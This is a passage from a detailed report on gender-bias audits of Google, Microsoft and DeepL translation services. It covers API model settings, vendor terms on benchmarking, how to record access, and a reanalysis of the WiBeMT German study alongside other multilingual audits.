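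The remaining single-word results include mistakes unrelated to gender. Google translated "printer" as the machine. Microsoft left "translator" in English and turned "garbage man" into "uomo spazzatura", literally "rubbish man". Microsoft made only "nurse" feminine in Italian. DeepL used feminine forms for "nurse" and "secretary" but also for "doctor" and "soldier", so its choices did not simply follow stereotypes.

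### What each API offers in late 2026

Typing a few hundred inputs into a website is feasible, but an audit with thousands of sentences needs an API. All three vendors' APIs now have settings that can affect which model handles a request.

| API | Default | Main alternative | Gender setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Translation | neural model, `general/nmt` | Translation LLM, based on Gemini | none listed |
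| Azure Translator, version 2026-06-06 | neural model | a large language model such as GPT-5.1 | male, female or neutral, with a large language model only |
| DeepL API | `latency_optimized` | `quality_optimized` | none listed |

Google Cloud's *Compare models* describes the neural model as the fastest and the Translation LLM as the highest in quality. Customers can also train their own versions of either, or supply examples for the LLM to imitate. Since Google Translate now uses Gemini models, an auditor who uses the API's default model may well be testing a different model from the one the website uses.

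Two audits can record the same setting and still have tested different models, because the names of these settings are not version numbers. Google Cloud's *enum TranslationModel*, a reference page for programmers, warns that the exact meaning of the older "base" setting may change over time.

DeepL does not let customers choose a model. DeepL's *Understanding Model Types* explains that the model setting sets a goal of either speed or quality, and that DeepL picks the model. For some language pairs, both options lead to the same model. If a request includes the setting, the response has a field called `model_type_used`, but in DeepL's example this field contains only "quality_optimized", which is the name of the goal rather than a model.

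In early 2026, according to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, API requests that specified no goal went to the Classic model, which was more than two years old, while requests for quality went to the newer Next-gen model. In blind tests that DeepL ran in April, human judges preferred Next-gen to every competitor tested, including Google's and Microsoft's services, whereas Classic lost to all but one of them. The tests covered general quality, not gender. An auditor who tested "DeepL" that spring could have been testing either the system the judges liked most or one of those they liked least.

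DeepL has since made a faster version of the Next-gen model the default. Visitors to its website could previously choose a model from a menu, but now they all get the model used for quality requests. The company also reserves the right to "quietly change" the model behind a setting if it considers the change a net benefit to users in quality and speed. The way the service handles gender could therefore change without an announcement.

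Microsoft treats its neural model as standard. To use a large language model, a customer has to set one up in Microsoft's Foundry service and then name it in the request, so a request that names none presumably goes to the neural model. An auditor can send up to 1,000 texts per request to the neural model but only 50 to a large language model.

Microsoft's gender setting needs particular care. The sample program in Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) translates a text that calls a doctor "she" into Spanish, with the gender set to "female" and the tone to "formal". An auditor who adapted this program without removing the gender line would be testing whether the model follows an instruction rather than what it does by default. Microsoft describes the setting as adapting a text to a specified gender, so a developer who wants both the feminine and masculine forms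 has to request each separately.

DeepL's API has no dedicated gender setting, but other inputs can influence the result. According to DeepL's *Translate text*, a request can include up to ten free-text instructions for some languages, including German and Italian, and a `context` field for background information that DeepL uses but does not translate. An auditor could use that field to test whether "The speaker is a woman" changes the translation of "I am a doctor". A test of default behaviour has to leave both the instructions and the `context` field empty.

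With these options, an auditor can test the default, which is what a developer gets without changing anything, or the best model on offer, which shows what the vendor can do. Either is reasonable, but comparing one vendor's default with another's best model would confuse a difference in settings with a difference between companies.

### Terms of use and published benchmarks

An auditor also has to check whether the contract allows testing the service and publishing the results. The three vendors' terms differ, and none of the clauses mentions bias audits.

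The business terms in DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions*, as they stood in November 2026, forbid customers to perform "benchmark or other capacity testing of DeepL's technical infrastructure" without written permission. The words "capacity" and "infrastructure" suggest tests of speed and load, and translating a few thousand test sentences would hardly count as one. But the same terms describe the API as access to "technical infrastructure based on machine learning", so the clause could also cover tests of the translations themselves. Asking DeepL for permission would settle the question. The terms also prohibit automated use of DeepL's paid web translator beyond what a human user would normally do, so a large audit has to use the API.

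For Google, the main evidence on benchmarking is second-hand. It comes from a post on a Google developer forum titled *DeWitt Clause*, the common name for contract terms that restrict the publication of benchmarks. The post quotes section 7 of Google Cloud's general service terms, which allows customers to run benchmark tests but requires Google's prior written consent to publish the results. Customers must also give Google the information needed to repeat the test, and let Google test the customers' own public products. The quoted text makes no exception for academic research. The poster was asking about a database and inserted its name into the quotation, but general terms would also apply to translation.

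The general part of Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020) did not contain this clause or any other rule on benchmarking, so the 2020 terms may have treated an audit differently from the current ones. They did forbid customers to use the translations to build or improve a translation system, so a researcher could measure bias in Google's output but could not use that output to train a less biased competitor.

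The benchmarking clause in a February 2025 version of Microsoft's *For Online Services* terms applies only to customers who offer a competing product. If such a customer publishes a comparison, Microsoft can demand the information needed to repeat it and access to the customer's own product. Microsoft lists the Translator API among the Azure services that its general online terms cover. The clause would therefore apply to a research team at a rival company but not to a university without a translation product.

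Terms change, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the terms that applied on the day of the test, along with any permission from the vendor.

### How audits have reported access

The main audits vary widely in how much they disclose about how and when they accessed the services. Rescigno and colleagues give the month, November 2019, and describe the websites' interfaces, which implies that they used the websites. Troles and Schmid used the APIs in July 2020. Piazzolla and colleagues report using the APIs on 4 November 2022. The first version of Kappl's 2025 paper gives no collection date.

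If an audit gives the exact day of the test, a reader can check the vendor's announcements to see whether a known change came before or after it. A month is enough unless the vendor changed something during that month. Without a date, a reader knows only that the researcher collected the translations before the paper appeared, and cannot tell whether a difference from another audit reflects the method or a newer model.

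Even the exact date of a test may not show which model was tested. DeepL switched its customers to the new default model in stages between 27 May and 15 June 2026 and could not give a date for any particular customer. Two auditors who sent identical requests on 5 June could have received translations from different models. If they kept the complete responses, they can at least compare them sentence by sentence to find any differences.

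### An example of an access record

A snapshot is the set of translations that a service returned in one dated collection, and an access record describes how the auditor obtained it. The record below is for an invented audit in which the auditor sends 200 English sentences to each API for translation into German.

| | Google | Microsoft | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endpoint** | Cloud Translation Advanced, global location | Azure Translator, Europe endpoint, version 2026-06-06 | DeepL API Pro, `/v2/translate` |
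| **Model setting** | `general/nmt` | neural model; no LLM deployment named | `quality_optimized` |
| **Language codes** | `en` to `de` | `en` to `de` | `EN` to `DE` |
| **Other settings** | plain text; no glossary | no gender, tone or reference translations | default formality; no context, instructions or glossary |
| **Date and time (UTC)** | 3 December 2026, 09:00–09:06 | 3 December 2026, 09:10–09:15 | 3 December 2026, 09:20–09:27 |
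| **Batching** | one sentence per request | one sentence per request | one sentence per request |
| **Failed requests** | none | 2, both resent at 09:15 | none |
| **Raw output** | 200 complete responses | 200 complete responses, with request IDs | 200 complete responses, with `model_type_used` and trace IDs |

The endpoint is the address the program sends its requests to. Microsoft's global endpoint usually passes each request to the nearest available data centre, while a regional one keeps processing within a known area. Choosing a region removes one possible explanation if the results later change, although Microsoft does not suggest that data centres translate differently.

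Each program should specify both languages, because a service that has to detect the source language might misidentify it in a very short sentence. It should also specify the model setting, even when it matches the default, because DeepL returns `model_type_used` only if the request includes the setting, and a vendor can change its default later.

Batching matters if sentences in the same request can influence each other's translations. DeepL states that it translates each text in a request independently, but the auditor would need the same assurance from Google and Microsoft. If an auditor joins several sentences into one text, "she" in the first could affect the gender of a noun in the second. Sending one sentence per request avoids both problems.

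The raw output should include the full response to every request, saved before anyone corrects, removes or classifies a translation. The trace ID in the DeepL column identifies a request in the company's logs, which would help if the auditor later had to ask DeepL about an unexpected result.

For a test on a website, the auditor would record the page and browser instead of the endpoint, note whether they were signed in, and save a screenshot of every result. The screenshots should show any paired translations, their order and the list of alternatives, so that someone else can apply a different counting rule.

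## The July 2020 comparison of DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate

WinoMT's score depends only on how a service translates occupation names. Troles and Schmid, computer scientists at the University of Bamberg, argued that this is too narrow, because the other words in a sentence can carry stereotypes too. Prates and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2018 when they put adjectives instead of jobs into their genderless sentences. Google Translate tended to use "she" for "shy" and "sad", and used "he" almost every time for "proud" and "cruel".

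To test the idea on a larger scale, Troles and Schmid built a challenge set, a collection of sentences designed to test one phenomenon, and named it WiBeMT. In July 2020 they sent its 70,686 English sentences to the APIs of DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate for translation into German. The set has three parts:

| Part | Sentences | Construction | Cue to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WinoBias sentences | 3,168 | two people from a list of 40 occupations | "he" or "she" |
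| WinoBias with adjectives | 63,360 | each original with each of 20 adjectives | "he" or "she" |
| Verb sentences | 4,158 | 42 verbs, each with 99 occupations | none |

WinoBias, the larger part of WinoMT, includes the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." DeepL translated "the developer" with the masculine form "den Entwickler". For the second part, the researchers placed an adjective before the occupation. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) quotes the example "The sassy cook prepared a dish for the teacher because she…". The verb sentences, such as "The receptionist crochets potholders", are short and mention one person.

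The first two parts are therefore unambiguous input, while the verb sentences are ambiguous.

### How word embeddings selected the adjectives and verbs

If the researchers had picked stereotyped words by intuition, they would have been testing the services against their own stereotypes. They used word embeddings instead. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, in this case a list of 300 numbers, which a program learns from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

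cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. A simple gender score for a word is its similarity to "he" minus its similarity to "she". "Brunette" is closer to "she", so its score is negative.

Troles and Schmid calculated this difference in four embeddings, trained on collections of about 6 billion to 840 billion words. They then repeated the calculation, replacing the two pronouns with 95 feminine words, such as "mother", and 108 masculine words, such as "uncle". This gave each word eight scores. They rescaled each score to run from −1 to 1, so that no single embedding would dominate, and combined them. As a check, they scored the occupations in the same way and found that the scores correlated strongly with the percentage of women in each job in the United States.

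The researchers worked inwards from both ends of ranked lists of 4,762 adjectives and 3,210 verbs, taking the first words that fitted their sentences. They skipped adjectives that don't describe people at work, such as "satin" and "luminous", as well as "pregnant", which most readers would take to describe a woman.

| | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives (all 20) | alluring, blonde, brunette, bubbly, lovely, married, perky, sassy, saucy, vivacious | affable, arrogant, debonair, eminent, grizzled, jovial, rascally, shifty, suave, wiry |
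| Verbs (12 of 42) | bake, dance, flirt, gossip, knit, sew | appoint, boast, brawl, gamble, preach, resign |

The feminine group is more strongly stereotyped than the masculine group when both are measured from the median adjective, which scored 0.189. Zero is not the neutral point because rescaling fixes only the most extreme words, at −1 and 1. The masculine adjectives lie 2.0 to 3.3 standard deviations from the median, and the feminine ones lie 2.8 to 5.6. Two of the feminine adjectives, "blonde" and "brunette", are gendered by spelling as well as by stereotype, since careful writers avoid these forms for men.

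The embeddings came from public collections of English text, not from the translation services. They show which words English writers associate with women and men. A service trained on other data may have learned somewhat different associations, which would weaken any effect the test could find.

### Hypotheses and statistical test

The researchers made three predictions:

1. Sentences with a feminine verb produce more feminine translations than sentences with a masculine verb.
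2. Adding a feminine adjective to a WinoBias sentence produces more feminine translations than leaving the sentence as it was.
3. Adding a masculine adjective produces more masculine translations than leaving the sentence as it was.

They classified the German nouns with their hand-made list instead of WinoMT's automatic method because they considered the list more accurate. Their main measure was feminine share, which excludes neutral translations and those they classified as wrong or inconclusive.

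To decide whether a difference could be chance, they used the chi-squared test. It compares the observed counts with those one would expect if the adjective or verb made no difference. DeepL's results with and without feminine adjectives show how it works (expected counts in brackets):

| | Feminine translations | Masculine translations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjective | 1,259 (1,473) | 1,758 (1,544) | 3,017 |
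| Feminine adjective | 15,092 (14,878) | 15,386 (15,600) | 30,478 |

Of all 33,495 translations, 48.8% are feminine. If adjectives had no effect, about 48.8% of the 3,017 translations without an adjective should be feminine too, which is where the 1,473 comes from. The test takes the difference between the two numbers in each cell, squares it, divides it by the expected number and adds up the four results:

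χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The sum is 66.6, or 66.3 with a standard correction for tables of this size. Troles and Schmid report the corrected figure. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so 66 is very strong evidence against chance alone.

The result would be strong evidence if each translation were a separate observation, but the translations are not fully independent. The 30,478 translations in the lower row come from the same 3,168 sentences, each repeated with ten adjectives. A service that makes the nurse in one sentence feminine will probably do so in the other nine versions. The published totals combine the ten adjectives, but the researchers could have compared each sentence with its own variants. That would also have shown whether all ten adjectives matter or whether one or two, perhaps "blonde" and "brunette", account for most of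 the effect.

### Verbs had a small effect

When no pronoun indicated a person's gender, all three services nearly always translated the person as a man. The percentages below are the shares of translations that were feminine, and each type of verb appeared in 2,079 sentences.

| | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine verbs | 242 (11.9%) | 149 (7.5%) | 120 (6.0%) |
| Masculine verbs | 135 (6.6%) | 104 (5.2%) | 109 (5.4%) |
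| χ² | 33.7 | 8.4 | not significant |

Troles and Schmid accepted their first hypothesis because two of the three services behaved as predicted. The result for DeepL is convincing, but the result for Microsoft rests on 45 additional feminine translations. Each verb appeared with 99 occupations, so two or three unusual verbs could have produced those additional translations.

The occupation affected the gender used in the translation far more than the verb did. The researchers divided the 99 occupations into three equal groups by gender score. For the masculine and neutral groups, the feminine share was below 2% in every service, even when the person was sewing or flirting. For the feminine group, it was 25.1% in DeepL, 19.0% in Microsoft and 17.6% in Google, so all three services mostly used the masculine even for jobs that English writers associate with women.

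The fact that verbs made little difference to gender in Google's translations is therefore not evidence of fairness. Troles and Schmid suggest that Google did better on this test only because it had the strongest general tendency towards the masculine. If a service already makes almost every noun masculine, a verb can change little. Troles and Schmid attribute the tendency partly to generic masculines in the German training data.

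The content of a sentence can have more effect on the gender used in its translation when the sentence names no occupation. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) tested first-person statements in nine Slavic languages, using DeepL, Google Translate, Amazon Translate and the open model NLLB. The systems used feminine forms for the speaker mostly in statements that fit a stereotype of women.

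### Accuracy for women and men

The original WinoBias sentences, without added adjectives, provide the plainest comparison of the services. Troles and Schmid published the counts, from which one can work out separate accuracy figures for women and men:

| Source and translation | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she", feminine noun (correct) | 1,162 | 916 | 812 |
| "she", masculine noun | 324 | 503 | 652 |
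| "he", masculine noun (correct) | 1,434 | 1,365 | 1,313 |
| "he", feminine noun | 97 | 125 | 164 |
| Neutral noun | 75 | 77 | 53 |
| Wrong or inconclusive | 76 | 182 | 174 |
| **Accuracy for "she"** | **78.2%** | **64.6%** | **55.5%** |
| **Accuracy for "he"** | **93.7%** | **91.6%** | **88.9%** |
| **Gender gap** | **15.5 points** | **27.1 points** | **33.4 points** |

Each accuracy figure is the number of correct translations divided by the number of all translations with a clearly feminine or masculine noun. DeepL's 78.2%, for example, is 1,162 out of 1,486.

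The services differed by less than five points for men and by almost 23 for women. Google Translate rendered 45 of every 100 women as men, which is not much better than chance. At each service, 77% to 80% of gender errors rendered women as men.

These figures cannot separate a masculine default from reliance on stereotypes, because the published counts combine the sentences that match occupational stereotypes with those that go against them.

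### Adjectives and the unexpected result

The pronouns in these sentences are split almost evenly between "he" and "she", so a perfect service would have a feminine share of about 50%. All three services started well below that and moved closer to it with either type of adjective:

| Feminine share | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjective | 41.7% | 35.8% | 33.2% |
| Feminine adjective | 49.5% | 42.5% | 40.1% |
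| Masculine adjective | 44.6% | 39.3% | 37.9% |

The second row matches the researchers' prediction. The third contradicts it, because describing someone as "grizzled" or "debonair" made a feminine translation more likely. The increases of 2.9, 3.5 and 4.7 points were all statistically significant. This is easy to miss in the July 2021 preprint, where Troles and Schmid mistakenly introduced the results for masculine adjectives with the word "feminine". They corrected the error in the version published that November, and the counts make clear that they meant masculine adjectives.

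The surprising result also undermined the second hypothesis. If any adjective raises the feminine share, the rise after "lovely" may not be due to the word's feminine stereotype. After seeing the data, Troles and Schmid therefore added a new hypothesis, that feminine adjectives produce more feminine translations than masculine adjectives do. The figures support it. The feminine share was higher with feminine adjectives than with masculine ones by 4.9 points for DeepL, 3.2 for Microsoft and 2.2 for Google. For Microsoft and Google, this difference is smaller than the increase from adding a masculine adjective to a sentence that had none.

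Feminine share is an awkward measure for these sentences, because the pronoun fixes the correct answer. Most of the errors turn women into men, so anything that makes a service more accurate will also raise its feminine share. Looking at women and men separately gives a clearer picture:

| Adjective | Pronoun | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | she | 78.2% | 64.6% | 55.5% |
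| Feminine | she | 89.6% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| Masculine | she | 84.0% | 72.5% | 65.8% |
| None | he | 93.7% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| Feminine | he | 88.8% | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| Masculine | he | 93.3% | 92.5% | 89.3% |

In their discussion, Troles and Schmid report that adding any adjective improved accuracy for "she" by 12 to 13 points and reduced it for "he" by 1 to 5. Their counts match this only for feminine adjectives. Masculine adjectives improved accuracy for women by 6 to 10 points and changed accuracy for men by no more than a point.

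The researchers accepted that adjectives reduced the bias in the output, but they were uneasy because they thought it could itself be discriminatory if describing a person makes that person more likely to be translated as a woman. If masculine adjectives simply pushed nouns towards the feminine, however, more men should have been translated as women, and hardly any were. The adjectives seem instead to have helped the services connect the pronoun with the right noun. "The grizzled developer" stands out more than "the developer", and a service that links "she" to the developer will choose "Entwicklerin". Feminine adjectives seem to have had this effect and also pushed nouns towards the feminine. With them, DeepL misgendered 11.2% of the men, up from 6.3%, and was slightly more accurate for women than for men.

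Nobody has confirmed that explanation, and Troles and Schmid leave the cause to further research. A test could put the adjective before the noun for the other person in the sentence. If the adjective works by drawing attention to a noun, accuracy should fall.

### An earlier test in a new light

Stanovsky and colleagues had tried something similar in 2019 under the heading "Fighting Bias with Bias". They put "handsome" before every noun referring to a man in WinoMT and "pretty" before every noun referring to a woman. With "pretty" added, the baker who messes up the kitchen was correctly translated as "la panadera". Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. They took this as a further sign of bias, with "pretty" making a feminine translation more likely and "doctor" a masculine one.

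Troles and Schmid reply that either adjective, added to every sentence regardless of the pronoun, would very likely have raised accuracy too. Their own counts make it possible to test this for German, by comparing three ways of adding adjectives:

| Overall accuracy | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjectives | 86.0% | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| Masculine adjectives for everyone | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.7% |
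| Feminine adjectives for everyone | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| Adjectives that match the pronoun | 91.5% | 84.2% | 78.7% |

For Microsoft and Google, matching the adjective to the person's gender gained only 0.2 points over giving everyone a feminine adjective. For DeepL it gained 2.3 points, so the stereotype contributed something in that system. The reinterpretation is well supported for these adjectives in German, but it remains a conjecture for "pretty" and "handsome" in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian because nobody ran the comparison in those languages.

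In February 2025, Hackenbuchner and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate ambiguous sentences without pronouns, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". They built the sentences from 30 of the WiBeMT occupations and 15 adjectives, and in March they gave the same sentences to two large language models. For male-dominated and mixed jobs, the adjective made practically no difference, because nearly all the translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine. For the ten female-dominated jobs, an average of 61% of the four systems' German translations were feminine with feminine adjectives, 51% with neutral ones and 40% with masculine ones.

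In these sentences, masculine adjectives went with fewer feminine translations, as Troles and Schmid had originally expected. This fits the idea that the pronoun caused the result that surprised them, since these sentences have no pronoun for an adjective to help a service link. The 40% may be somewhat too low because one of the five masculine adjectives was "stable", which the systems often translated as a building for horses, and such errors count in the total.

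Hackenbuchner and colleagues' result differs less from WiBeMT's than they suggest. In both studies, the occupation had more influence than the other words around it when no pronoun gave the gender. They see a strong influence of adjective stereotypes in WiBeMT, but the difference between feminine and masculine adjectives there never exceeded five points.

### When failed translations decide the order

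The masculine adjectives had another effect, which the accuracy figures conceal. They made Microsoft and Google fail far more often:

| Translations classed as wrong or inconclusive | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjective | 2.4% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Feminine adjective | 2.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Masculine adjective | 2.7% | 19.1% | 13.9% |

Troles and Schmid do not explain the jump. Several of the masculine adjectives, such as "rascally" and "wiry", are rare words, and a service that has trouble with one may also mistranslate the noun next to it. Troles and Schmid put the test set and related data online, so another researcher could look into this.

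Microsoft Translator translated women as men in 3,405 sentences with masculine adjectives and in exactly 3,405 with feminine ones. Both the preprint and the published version give these counts. The match appears to be a coincidence rather than a copying error, because the six counts for each type of adjective add up to 31,680, the number of sentences sent, and reproduce the feminine shares reported in the text.

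These are the counts for masculine adjectives, with women and men combined:

| | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 26,922 | 20,909 | 20,852 |
| Wrong gender | 3,406 | 4,368 | 5,983 |
| Neutral noun | 483 | 346 | 447 |
| Wrong or inconclusive | 869 | 6,057 | 4,398 |

Microsoft made far fewer gender errors than Google but failed far more often in other ways. Which of them did better depends on how an auditor treats those failures:

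| Scoring rule | DeepL | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only feminine and masculine translations count | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.7% |
| Every output counts, and only the correct gender is a success | 85.0% | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Every output counts, and a neutral noun is also a success | 86.5% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

Microsoft's five-point lead over Google shrinks to 0.2 points under the second rule, a difference of 57 translations out of 31,680. Under the third, Google leads by 44 translations. The third rule is quite reasonable, since a noun like "Reinigungskraft" ("cleaner") is good German and misgenders nobody. DeepL comes first under all three rules. Without adjectives, the order is DeepL, Microsoft, Google under every rule.

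The failures also partly weaken the surprising finding that masculine adjectives help women. If every output is counted, adding a masculine adjective lowered the share of women whom Microsoft translated correctly from about 58% to 57%, while Google's share rose from 51% to 55% and DeepL's from 73% to 79%. The finding is therefore secure for DeepL, fairly secure for Google and doubtful for Microsoft. Microsoft's apparent gain may only mean that many of the sentences it would have got wrong were excluded from the calculation.

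### Limits

Troles and Schmid say that comparing the services was not one of their main research questions, and that they included the comparison because users might be interested. They ran statistical tests on verbs and adjectives but not on the differences between services. They also do not report the model settings they used.

The study covers a single language pair, so the researchers say its results cannot be generalised. German has a regular feminine ending for most occupations ("Entwickler", "Entwicklerin"), so a service that handles it well might still do badly in a language that forms feminine nouns less predictably.

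The 70,686 sentences are artificial and less varied than a reader might expect from a set that size. Few people would write phrases such as "grizzled receptionist" or "saucy machinist" outside a test set. The researchers present the size, nearly 20 times that of WinoMT, as an advantage because a developer would find it harder to tune a system to so many sentences. But 90% of them are WinoBias sentences with one word added, and the verb part uses only 42 verbs.

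The comparison treats gender as binary. Every pronoun in the test set is "he" or "she", and a service that often chose a neutral German noun would get no credit for it. Troles and Schmid acknowledge that the set does not measure how the services treat people who are neither women nor men, and they propose extending it.

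## Other audits of masculine and feminine forms, 2019 to 2026

In the July 2020 German test by Troles and Schmid, DeepL made the fewest gender errors, followed by Microsoft and then Google. In audits of other languages, DeepL usually does better than the other two, although in one audit it lost its lead when the sentences described people as intelligent instead of beautiful. Whether Google or Microsoft does better depends on the language. In a 2025 audit, a large language model did better than all three services on sentences that made each person's gender clear. When the source leaves gender open, language models usually produce masculine forms too.

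### From English into eight languages, 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues sent the 3,888 WinoMT sentences to the APIs of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the translation company SYSTRAN. They did not test DeepL. They do not say when they collected the translations, so the scores describe the services at some point before the paper appeared in 2019.

The table shows gender accuracy in per cent, counting unscorable translations as errors. For Google and Microsoft, it also gives the gender gap (ΔG) and the stereotype gap (ΔS), both in points.

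| From English into | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN | Google ΔG / ΔS | Microsoft ΔG / ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.4 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 48.6 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 30.2 |
| French | 63.6 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 45.0 | 6.4 / 26.7 | 36.4 / 29.7 |
| Spanish | 53.1 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 45.6 | 23.4 / 21.3 | 36.8 / 23.2 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 38.9 | 32.9 / 21.5 | 39.8 / 17.0 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 36.8 / 11.4 | 42.1 / 8.5 |
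| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 41.3 | – | 28.9 | 43.6 / 10.8 | 46.9 / 11.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 46.6 | 7.9 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 32.9 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 43.7 / 16.1 | 48.3 / 13.4 |

Google did better than Microsoft in five languages and worse in three. Their averages across all eight were close, at about 49% and 47%, but Google led by 19 points in French and Microsoft by 15 in German. An audit of only one of those two languages would have found a clear winner, but which one would have depended on the language. Microsoft also led Google in German in a separate test in July 2020. Amazon came first in four of the seven languages it covered.

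Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy in the table. Their ΔG was zero but their ΔS was 30 points, so stereotypes explain most of their errors, rather than a masculine default. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of only 5.3, roughly what one would expect from a service that uses masculine forms for nearly everyone.

The lowest scores are weak evidence of which service is better. Since 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences concern men, a service that made everybody masculine would score 47% if the scoring program could identify the gender in every translation. Almost half of the scores in the table are below that, including every score for Italian, Russian and Ukrainian. The program probably found no usable gender in many of those translations, so a difference of two or three points between services in these languages could come from the scoring.

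### Natural text, November 2022

Piazzolla and colleagues tested Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT, a service aimed at professional translators, on the TED talk sentences of MuST-SHE. They collected the translations on 4 November 2022. Besides gender accuracy, they measured general quality with BLEU, a standard score based on how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

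| From English into | | DeepL | Google | ModernMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gender accuracy | 76.3% | 73.4% | 72.9% |
| | BLEU | 44.7 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| French | Gender accuracy | 73.4% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| | BLEU | 40.3 | 40.9 | 39.2 |
| Italian | Gender accuracy | 77.4% | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| | BLEU | 37.8 | 36.8 | 36.9 |

DeepL had the highest gender accuracy in all three languages, though its lead over Google in French was less than a point. Google had the highest BLEU score in Spanish and French. The service with the best general quality is therefore not necessarily the one that handles gender best. Stanovsky and colleagues found something similar in 2019 with a research model that had won the previous year's main English–German translation contest. It got the gender right in 52.5% of the WinoMT sentences, less often than Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

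Accuracy was much lower for feminine words than for masculine words, a gap the overall figures don't show. The three services got about 90% of masculine words right on average, but none got more than about 66% of feminine words right in any language. The lowest score for feminine words was 49%, for Google's Italian translations.

Most of this difference comes from the ambiguous first-person sentences. When the speaker was a woman, Google used the feminine in Italian for only 9.2% of the words that the test could score. DeepL did so for 36.7% in Italian, 25.6% in Spanish and 20% in French. Because these sentences don't indicate the speaker's gender, the figures measure how the systems guess rather than how often they make errors. In sentences with a cue such as "she", the difference between women and men fell to at most about 12 points, and DeepL's Spanish translations showed no difference.

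DeepL's greater use of the feminine does not by itself explain its higher overall accuracy, because MuST-SHE balances women and men. A service that used more feminine forms at random would gain about as much on the women's sentences as it lost on the men's. To gain overall, it has to do better where there is a cue to gender, or pick up hints about the speaker from the topic and wording.

The services performed worst on occupations and other nouns. All three got more than 95% of masculine nouns right, but only DeepL's Italian translations passed 50% for feminine nouns, at 57.4%. All three Italian translations used the masculine "scienziato" for a woman who said "As a scientist, I have access to high-tech equipment", and they also used masculine forms for women who called themselves historians, professors, researchers or experts. The difference in accuracy between masculine and feminine forms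 was about 20 points at most for articles and pronouns, but more than 50 in most cases for nouns, verbs and descriptive adjectives. Audits that score only occupations therefore test the services where they are weakest, and probably overstate how often a gendered word in ordinary text is wrong.

Only four or five masculine nouns became feminine in each of Spanish and Italian. In one example, a doctor identified as "he" says that a patient has been "making liar out of me". Google and ModernMT both translated "liar" as "bugiarda", the feminine form in Italian.

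### Translations that make writers sound older and more male

A translation can change how the writer comes across even when every gendered word is right. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, tested this with Trustpilot customer reviews whose writers had given their age and gender. For each of five languages they took about 400 reviews, half by women (48% for Italian), with ages in proportion to the country's population. Google, DeepL and Microsoft's Bing translated the English reviews into the other four languages, and the reviews in those languages into English.

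The researchers then trained a program for each language to guess an author's gender from short sequences of letters, using about 5,000 other reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews that these programs attributed to women.

| Reviews | Original text | Google | Microsoft | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German into English | 48 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| Italian into English | 47 | 37 | 43 | 36 |
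| Dutch into English | 49 | 47 | 47 | 44 |
| French into English | 47 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| English into German | 49 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| English into Italian | 49 | 45 | 44 | 41 |
| English into Dutch | 49 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| English into French | 49 | 49 | 52 | 54 |

German and Italian reviewers sounded much more male in English translation. The English translations also made authors seem older, mainly because the program classified too many of them as being in their fifties. Hovy and colleagues suggest that the services learned from text written disproportionately by older men.

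The German results cast doubt on that explanation. The programs classified more reviews as written by men after translation from German into English, and more as written by women after translation from English into German, with all three services and by similar amounts. Hovy and colleagues suggest that one shift may be the inverse of the other. But the same pattern could arise if traits that the English program associates with men are common in text translated from German, whoever wrote it. The programs were also not very accurate, scoring between 0.62 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. Human translations of the same reviews would help to separate the two explanations, because the services could not have caused a shift that also appeared there.

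The services hardly differed. Averaged over the four languages translated into English, the programs classified 41% of DeepL's translations as written by women, compared with about 43% for each of the other services. DeepL did better than the others with feminine nouns, but not with style.

### Source languages that already mark gender

French and Italian mark gender on nouns, articles and adjectives, so translation between them might be expected to give better results than translation from English, which offers few clues to gender. Marzi (2021) tested this in *La traduction automatique neuronale et les biais de genre*. She built sentences of the form "Une [profession] très [adjective] est entrée dans la salle" ("A very [adjective] [profession] entered the room") from 73 occupations. Each occupation appeared in both languages, for a woman and for a man, once with an adjective of appearance,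 such as "belle" ("beautiful"), and once with an adjective of competence, such as "intelligente". She ran the resulting 584 sentences through Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator, whose websites she last consulted on 7 February 2021.

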